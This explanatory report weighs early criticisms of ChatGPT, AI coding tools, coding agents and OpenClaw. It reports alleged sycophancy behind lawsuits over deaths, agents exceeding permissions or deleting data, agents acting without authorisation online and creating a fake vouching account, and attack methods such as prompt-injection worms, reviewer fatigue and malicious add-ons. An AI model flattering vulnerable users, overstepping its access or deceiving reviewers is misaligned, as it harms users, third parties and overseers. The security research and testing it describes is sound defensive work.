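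Engineers who warned that a popular chatbot would need more computing power than its company had were right, but the product's success caused the shortage. Companies could manage it by charging heavy users more, limiting each person's use, and buying more computing power. As with GitHub's Copilot, customers bore some of the burden by paying more or waiting.

### Flattery and lawsuits over deaths

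OpenAI said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT could "challenge incorrect premises". The company demonstrated this with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. An earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and offered to imagine the visit anyway.

Some of the most serious complaints since then are that ChatGPT agreed with people when it should have challenged them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. That August Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to kill him.

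Soelberg's family is suing OpenAI in federal court, and his mother's estate has a separate case in a California state court. OpenAI argued that the federal case shouldn't go ahead alongside the state one. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The state case has since joined a dozen others against the company.

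In another case, Sam Nelson, who was 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. They say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use and warned him of the risks, but began giving him information on doses and combinations after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024. They accuse the company of skipping safety tests to keep up with Google and other competitors.

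OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called Nelson's death heartbreaking. He told CNA that the version of ChatGPT involved was no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide people to real-world help.

More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports on a mother who is suing and blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three new cases against OpenAI. One is by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide that April. They allege that he talked to ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that the company alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over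 death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His conversations were in 2026, well after Nelson's death, so the case may test the newer safeguards that OpenAI describes.

These are allegations, and we can't infer from the number of lawsuits how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. ChatGPT has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have used it recently even if it played no part. But most families never see the conversations, and few of those who do will sue. The records in these cases could provide much better evidence of what the chatbot said and what OpenAI knew.

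The early critics had foreseen some of this. Marcus's porcelain example was about dangerous health advice, and OpenAI itself warned in 2022 that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". The critics said much less about what might happen when a vulnerable person talked to a chatbot for months.

The cases also show a limit to releasing a product to learn from its users. OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers that came up in ordinary use. People can report a mistake they notice, but someone whose delusions the chatbot supports may be satisfied with it. Ratings have a similar weakness. OpenAI admitted at launch that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which had made ChatGPT wordy. A company that trains a model on what people like can end up with one that tells them what they want to hear.

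### Verdict on the four claims

The critics were right that ChatGPT made false statements, and OpenAI agreed from the start. They were also right that it did so often, at least in 2022, when Stack Overflow's moderators couldn't keep up with the wrong answers. Accuracy has improved since, but people still have to check what ChatGPT tells them when a mistake would matter. The product could succeed despite this flaw, though users bear much of the burden. The critics were also right about the capacity problem, which was fixed, although companies have to fix it again whenever demand exceeds their plans.

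It is not yet settled whether the early critics were right about how severe the harm would be. Marcus's prediction about society was too vague to judge right or wrong, and the courts haven't yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible for the deaths.

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Marcus wrote that "these models are here to stay", and that was what alarmed him. He did not predict that ChatGPT would fail in the market. That prediction would have been badly wrong, since ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and 100 million weekly users within a year, according to VentureBeat. Criticism of the same flaw in Galactica was "right and decisive".

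## Does insecure code stop AI coding tools from succeeding?

Security researchers have warned since 2021 that AI coding tools write insecure code, and most later studies support this warning. Programmers and beginners have adopted the tools anyway. Code is harder to judge than a draft letter, because a program with a serious security flaw may still do everything its author wanted.

### The first experiments

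In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested it that summer in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs, asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one, and threw out the completions that weren't valid code. About 40% of the remaining 1,689 programs had security vulnerabilities.

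The researchers wrote the unfinished programs so that a naive completion could contain a well-known weakness. For example, Copilot had to finish the login code for a website, where the easy solution lets an attacker in by SQL injection. They checked each program only for that weakness, and they didn't ask human programmers to complete the same programs. So 40% is Copilot's failure rate on programs written to be easy to get wrong, and we can't tell from it whether a human programmer would have done better.

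In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared people coding with and without an AI assistant. They randomly assigned 33 participants to have an assistant and 14 to work without one. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates. All of them worked on five short tasks containing security traps, and everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
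|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. But each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points of its results, so a few people could have changed the outcome. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the p-value for the difference was 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

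In the same study, people with the assistant were more confident that their code was secure, even though they often wrote less secure answers. This matters because people who think their code is secure are unlikely to check it. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

In the same year, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in the language C, with AI suggestions for half of them. Three of the researchers then read the code without knowing who had had help. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe flaws with AI and 2.09 without. The students with AI had written more code, so they had slightly fewer flaws per line. Sandoval and colleagues concluded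 that AI help raised the rate of severe flaws per line by at most 10%. In the programs written with AI help, 63% of the flaws were in code the students had written themselves.

The results of these experiments differ partly because the researchers studied different questions. Pearce and colleagues measured what Copilot suggested with nobody there to reject it, and they chose risky situations. Another team, cited by Sandoval and colleagues, gave Copilot general programming problems and found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of its answers.

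The results of the two experiments with human comparison groups differ less than they appear to, because Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their C task. Their other tasks often depended on specialist knowledge, such as which encryption library is safe. People without the assistant had to look this up and might come across a warning, while people with it could copy an answer that worked. Students managing memory in C make many mistakes without any help, and an AI tool can easily do no worse than their average of two severe flaws per function.

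In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote security-related code with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, particularly on the harder tasks, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. They all knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. The tools sell largely because buyers can see that the code works but can't easily see its flaws.

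### Applications that nobody reviewed

In these experiments a person still decided which code to keep. Since early 2025, many people have given up most of that control through vibe coding, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for describing software to an AI system and accepting the code it writes while reading little or none of it.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited web applications built mostly by AI. They searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds applications from a description. From 74,800 projects, they kept 9,041 in which AI had made the first set of changes and at least 90% of all changes, and had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications that anybody could visit, and they picked 200 at random to audit.

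Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to confirm it with a harmless probe of the live site. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,287 candidates that survived this step and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. Two outside reviewers independently examined 20 of the applications and found no flaws that this process had missed.

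Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high. The most common problem was a failure to check whether a user was allowed to see or change something, which affected 64% of the applications. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information. In another case, the login code let in anyone who supplied a registered email address, and it contained a note to add a password check later.

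The random sample of 200 has a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way, so the bigger concern is how projects got into the pool. The 90% rule excluded projects in which people had rewritten much of the AI's code, and the search covered only public code on GitHub. The result therefore applies to applications that people published with very little editing, not to all code written with AI help.

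More than half of the vulnerabilities involved breaking security rules that the user hadn't stated, such as running checks on the server rather than in the visitor's browser. To test whether better instructions would help, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its earlier state and had an agent redo the job. With a short, plain request, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and a ready-made set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%.

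Filling the request with technical detail made things worse, raising the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details more literally. The strongest model did no better than the middle one. In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent noted the security risk but still produced the insecure code.

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, also found fewer security problems when the prompt included security requirements. He had Claude Code build six web applications twice, first from a plain description and then with a general list of security requirements added. He confirmed 51 security problems in the plain versions and 24 in the versions with the requirements. All 13 problems he rated critical or high were in the plain versions. He generated each version only once and judged the severity himself, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

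The worst flaw was a secret key written into the code, which an attacker could use to forge another user's login. Andročec confirmed by hand that an attacker could exploit it, which none of the automatic scanners had shown. An amateur who runs a scanner and gets no serious warning may therefore still have a serious problem. A list of requirements takes little effort to add, but a beginner has to know to ask for it, unless the company that sells the tool adds it for everyone.

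Andročec describes an experiment in which a coding agent solved 61% of 200 realistic tasks, but only 10.5% securely, and hints about the likely vulnerability barely helped. At the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that newer models were progressing slowly.

### Flaws traced back to AI tools

Flaws in a sample of small projects could be harmless if nobody uses the software. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech instead searches public security advisories for flaws written by AI. It counts an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, when it can trace the faulty code to an AI tool.

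Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 such vulnerabilities between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of critical or high severity. This was still the current count when Panorama's *Vibe Coding* came out, some time after mid-July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly number rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code would produce the same rise even if the code were no worse.

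The lab linked 78 of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned to AI, but AI may have caused more of the flaws. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher there, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The lab can trace a flaw to AI only if the tool left a mark in the project's history, and many projects remove these marks. OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confidently link only about 20 to AI. Zhao estimated that the true total across all projects was five to ten times the number detected, or several hundred.

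### Would human-written applications pass the same test?

Deng and colleagues didn't audit any human-written applications, so they have no human rate to compare with their 91%. Older research suggests that people would also do badly. Perry and colleagues cite a finding that 95% of Android apps had vulnerabilities because their developers had misused encryption tools. That research looked for only one type of mistake in phone apps, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

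The share of applications with at least one flaw is also a poor way to compare programmers. Among the vulnerable applications that Deng and colleagues found, the median had six vulnerabilities. If a more careful programmer had an independent 50% chance of avoiding each of the six, they would halve the number of flaws on average, but the application would still have at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. Comparing the number and severity of flaws would be more informative.

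The few direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written code are mixed. Andročec describes an experiment in which Copilot repeated known vulnerabilities in about a third of cases, but wasn't consistently worse than human developers. The test favoured Copilot because it used places where people had already made the mistake. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) cites an analysis by CodeRabbit that found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code, and 2.74 times as many cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, which let an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. The 1.7 figure includes many problems unrelated to security, and CodeRabbit sells automated code reviews, so it benefits if people think AI code needs reviewing.

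A fair comparison would run Deng and colleagues' audit on 200 human-written applications of similar size and age. Most of them would probably fail, though perhaps with fewer or milder flaws. The right comparison also depends on who would otherwise have built the software. If a clinic would have hired a professional, the AI's code should be compared with professional work, but if a hobbyist would have built nothing, every flaw is an extra one. AI tools could write safer code than the average programmer and still increase the total number of vulnerabilities, because people build so much more software with them. If each application had half as many flaws but there were three times as many applications, the total would rise by 50%.

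### Adoption and what it has produced

This evidence has not held back sales much. According to Xie, more than half of professional developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey said they used AI coding tools every day. *November Inflection* (2026), on software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates a jump in the tools' abilities to November 2025, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand late that year after almost four decades of programming.

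Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems that May. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure covers everything Anthropic sells, so we can't credit all of it to coding, but insecure code clearly hasn't driven customers away.

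Anthropic also had a security failure on 31 March 2026, when it published a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, that included a file containing about 512,000 lines of the tool's private source code. Xie traces this to a packaging mistake, and treats it as a failure of vibe coding because the head of Claude Code's development had said that Claude Code wrote all of his own contributions to the tool. His statement doesn't establish that AI wrote the packaging settings, or that a person would have got them right. Most of the loss fell on Anthropic.

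Customers may tolerate flaws in AI-written code because they already tolerate them in other code. TechRadar's *Nearly all firms admit they have shipped code they know is vulnerable* reports a survey by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of organisations said they often or sometimes knowingly shipped vulnerable code. Checkmarx sells tools for finding such code, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, a company that releases vulnerable code to meet a deadline is unlikely to reject a tool that writes code faster but with similar flaws.

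More code does not necessarily mean much more useful software. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involved a bit more than twice as much coding activity as before.

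Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases in ways this count doesn't measure, and some probably went into code that nobody finished or approved. Reviewers have the same problem as Stack Overflow's moderators, since AI makes it much quicker to propose a change than to check one. Security flaws in unreleased code don't hurt the public, so the gap between activity and releases also limits the damage. But a company can pay for a coding tool because its programmers produce more, long before it knows whether its customers benefit.

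### Moltbook and Lovable

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook by telling an AI agent to build a discussion site like Reddit for AI agents (Krebs on Security, 2026). Schlicht said he "didn't write a single line of code". Less than a week later, the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which had posted more than 100,000 messages. One of the agents reportedly found a bug in the site's code, and others wrote a fix.

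These numbers are a weak sign of success. One person can register many agents, and if there were close to 100,000 messages, more than 90% of the agents had never posted. The site attracted attention, and its code worked well enough to run it. But a bug that agents fixed and a week of rapid growth are not enough to judge its security or its value as a business, so the verdict on the site is "not yet settled".

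Lovable has a longer record. A 2025 entry in the CVE list, CVE-2025-48757, describes a flaw in the databases behind sites built with it. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. These databases depend on row-level security, rules that limit which records each visitor may read or change. The rules on the affected sites were inadequate, so an attacker could access users' data without logging in. A site with this flaw works normally for its owner, who sees the right records and has no reason to suspect that strangers can see them too.

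By early 2026 Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day. In Deng and colleagues' sample, the share of applications with vulnerabilities was similarly high for Lovable and Claude Code. If 11% of Lovable's new applications went online, as in their wider collection, and 91% of those were vulnerable, people would publish about 10,000 vulnerable applications a day. The real number may be much lower, since Deng and colleagues left out trivial projects. Many of the applications that do go online will also have few visitors and little worth stealing.

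The security researchers were right that the flaw existed, was common and could be severe, although a count of exploitable flaws doesn't measure how much data attackers have taken. TechRadar mentions an investigation that found more than 5,000 vibe-coded applications exposing company or personal data, including medical and financial records. The people in those records usually didn't choose the coding tool and may never learn that a site exposed them. Lovable's customers are the people who build the sites, and they got the visible results they paid for. Although the warnings were right, insecure code has so far not stopped Lovable, or AI coding tools in general, from succeeding commercially.

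## What happened when users stopped approving each step an agent takes?

Coding agents run commands as well as write code, and a bad command can do damage before anyone reviews the code. As a safeguard, engineers originally required a person to approve each action. Many users bypassed this safeguard, and in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default instead on most Claude Code plans. By then the company had evidence that people who approve commands all day miss most of the dangerous ones.

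### Why people stopped reading the prompts

Willison told an audience in October 2025 that with Claude Code's permission prompts on, users have to follow everything the agent does and approve something every few steps. He suspected that many people who saw little value in coding agents had never tried one with the prompts off.

Programmers call running an agent without approval prompts "YOLO mode". According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), people accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The paper examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through without review, in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision, and some reports involved both.

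An approval prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do, so reading the prompt carefully helps little. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that tools often show a detailed preview before an agent edits a file, but only one line of text before it runs a command.

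Practice can also make people worse at reviewing. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when in a hurry. Repeated approvals could therefore reflect a user's exhaustion, even if a tool treats them as a sign of trust. Attackers could exploit this too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

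In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them, so the figure doesn't prove that people weren't reading. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. But people can reject a plan because they want something else built, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

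The settings people chose are stronger evidence that they had given up reviewing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. People with broad rules still saw some prompts, which may have made them feel safer than they were.

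Users who turn off the prompts may still be supervising the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* summarises Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a better use of their attention than confirming every command, since they can step in when the work goes wrong. But it doesn't help when the agent works overnight or when a harmful command takes effect before anyone can stop it.

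A sandbox can remove many of the approval prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. Anthropic has reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside one cut prompts by 84%. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and a sandbox with the wrong settings may fail to restrict the agent at all. Many users preferred to turn the prompts off instead.

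### People against an automated check

Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A classifier checks each action and tries to identify any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

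Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare the check with human review. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, whereas auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also published how often the person and the check disagreed, from which we can work out the rest:

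| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these human reviewers to auto mode would have helped very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the reviewers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, we would expect the reviewers to have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

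The testers may have been less careful than real users because none of their own work was at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic, which sells the product, paid for the study, but the gap is so large that modest errors wouldn't reverse it.

A more important gap in the evidence is the lack of data on false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this study but been useless. Anthropic's August article gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included at least one block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes.

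Auto mode could also lead people to use agents more. In the study, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11.0%. If people who switched to auto mode ran into nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic says that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which is far below an eightfold increase. But pull requests are a poor measure of how many commands an agent runs, and the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive already.

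Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. It had a model rate how harmful each session was and judge whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it partly by the kind of work they were doing. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary session ends in serious harm.

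The check missed some attacks designed to get past it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. Since Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, 7% isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use.

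### The 720 prompt-injection attempts

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a separate test of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't see in advance, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

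Anthropic doesn't say outright whether each of the three models faced all 720 attempts or they shared them, but its other results suggest that each faced all 720. With auto mode and the prompts both off, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 for each of three models). If the models had shared 720 attempts, a single success would have been 0.14%.

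The test is also weak evidence for auto mode itself, because the models resisted almost every attack without it, leaving only about two successes for it to prevent. Trajectory's results for a rival product are better evidence that automated review helps. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and no review, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published, so the current figure may differ.

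Trajectory had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas real attackers can refine theirs against the model they are targeting. Later in August, Willison relayed a report from Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, of a way to bypass auto mode.

In his October 2025 talk, Willison rejected using AI to detect prompt injection, arguing that a defence that works only most of the time isn't useful for security. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

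These two positions are compatible. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands would prevent most accidents, but attackers look for whatever the check misses. Willison was more worried about attackers. He wrote that the newest models were so good at finding ways through firewalls that he wanted to work harder on running agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

### Accidents without an attacker

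The best-known accidents with coding agents involve deleted data, as in the Replit case. In April 2026 an agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, a software company that later recovered at least some of it.

An agent can delete a live database by mistake only if it issues a destructive command and the system carries the command out. Telling the agent not to touch the database makes such a command less likely, but the agent may not follow the instruction. Giving the agent credentials that don't allow it to delete the database makes the command fail even if the agent issues it. If the agent does delete the database, the owner can still recover the data from a backup, provided the agent couldn't delete the backup too.

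After one such case spread widely online, many people blamed the user. Marcus, in *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, called this "half" right. The user should have kept separate backups, as any experienced programmer would know. But Marcus noted that the agents don't always follow this rule either, and companies have sold these tools to many people who aren't experienced programmers. If a company advertises that its customers can develop software without expertise, it can hardly rely on them to know how to do so safely.

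Anthropic has described three mistakes that auto mode stopped its own staff's agents from making. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the account.

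The upload shows how a useful habit can become dangerous. Agents are designed to try another way when the first one fails, and users are usually glad of this when they come back to a finished task. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond the task. Claude could publish the report without any hacking because it already had a way to reach the public site.

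Auto mode stopped these actions, but tighter access would have made them less dangerous. An agent that can't reach public sites can't publish a confidential report there, and one without permission to grant administrative roles can't grant them by mistake. Anthropic chose these three examples to show the check working, so we can't tell from them how often it fails. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

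Where people do review actions, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should show whether an action can be undone. People could then approve recoverable actions quickly and save their attention for the rest. Anthropic has added something similar to auto mode, which now checks whether a programmer has unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them.

The warning that unattended coding agents would cause accidental damage was right, but these accidents don't seem to have put many programmers off using the agents. After the PocketOS accident, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions still started with the prompts off. Companies were adopting auto mode too, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic's figures don't show whether Replit lost customers.

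### The "Challenger disaster" prediction

On a podcast in January 2026, Willison predicted that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year, referring to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He later wrote that he based this on how vulnerable coding agents are to prompt injection. He also used the prediction to recommend Rehberger's essay about the normalisation of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept breaking its safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. Willison included himself in the criticism, saying that he ran agents with almost complete control of his computer and concluded that this was fine each time the computer came to no harm.

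The worst version he imagined was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Injected instructions would take over a programmer's agent and make it copy them into any software packages the programmer could publish. Other programmers would install those packages, and their agents would then copy the instructions into their own packages.

Willison seems to think that prompt injection hasn't caused a Challenger-style disaster. In *Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) published an index to an interview recorded on 16 November, with the heading "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection". This verdict is provisional, because he made the index with Claude's help and gave the interview with six weeks of the year left. In August he had written that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

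Agents did cause serious security incidents in 2026, but not of the kind he predicted. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an incident the same index lists under a separate heading. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents' hacking abilities with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. According to Willison, it found 19 instances in 122 attempts of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created a second account to vouch for it. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

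These agents were attacking other people's systems while trying to complete a test. Willison had warned about outsiders taking over the agents of ordinary programmers who had got used to running them without restrictions. Counting any alarming incident with an agent as confirmation would make his prediction much broader than it was.

A demonstration from July came closer to his worm, although it involved a word processor rather than a coding agent. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a document could get Microsoft's Copilot for Word to copy them into new documents, which could then pass them on. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before he published, but had not found one that worked against every version of the attack. This is good evidence that such a worm is possible, but not that anybody has released one.

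If 2026 ends without a disaster, Willison will have been wrong about the timing, but the weakness he based his prediction on remains. It is not yet settled whether unattended coding agents will suffer a severe prompt-injection attack.

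## How did OpenClaw grow while security researchers warned against it?

OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model use a person's email, files, messaging apps and command line. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started it as an experiment and released it in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, its earlier names were WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. OpenClaw's users let an agent act in their personal lives about as freely as Claude Code's users, mostly programmers, let one work on code. Security researchers began warning against it almost as soon as it became popular.

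### Why the useful version is also the risky one

The user chooses a model, and OpenClaw connects it to chat apps, tools and a memory kept in files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's instructions are also in files, which it can rewrite. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, so the agent can answer an email without being asked. An agent on a personal computer also has access by default to all the machine's files, credentials and services.

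People used OpenClaw to clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. To check someone in, an agent has to find the booking in their email and send their details to the airline, so it needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, that giving AI agents more access makes them "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous. He thought OpenClaw's developers could fix individual vulnerabilities but couldn't easily solve the underlying problem, because the agent's ability to act on its own was its appeal.

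### The first warnings

On 29 January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks published *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. By then, more than 85,000 people had starred the project on GitHub (roughly like bookmarking it) in about a week.

Two weeks later, Shea-Blymyer advised the average user to stay away from OpenClaw. Ben Seri, of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that people should experiment with it as if they were handling explosives in a chemistry lab. He expected large companies to adopt it much more slowly than hobbyists. On 23 February, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI* that making this kind of AI secure enough for businesses could take longer than the market realised. Seri and Olson were forecasting slow adoption by companies, and none of the three predicted that OpenClaw would fail.

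Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists were trying OpenClaw first, because researchers could learn how such agents fail before companies relied on them. This is the argument for releasing early, but it meant that the hobbyists bore the harm from those failures.

### Installations exposed to the internet

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 publicly reachable OpenClaw installations on 31 January, according to SecurityWeek (2026). *SoK* (2026), a review of research on add-ons for agents, reports more than 135,000 across 82 countries.

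Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking their systems, explained on X that if OpenClaw is badly configured, an outsider can read months of private messages and the agent's settings, including every password and key it uses. The outsider can also change what the owner sees, for example by hiding messages. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly found hundreds of badly configured servers in a quick search.

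The larger figures don't measure how many installations were open in this way, since a scanner can find an installation that still asks for a password, and they don't count break-ins. They are useful evidence of adoption, though, because Censys found programs that people had set up, whereas anyone can star a project with one click without installing it.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can give their agent new abilities by installing add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace called ClawHub. The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classified 341 as malicious, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

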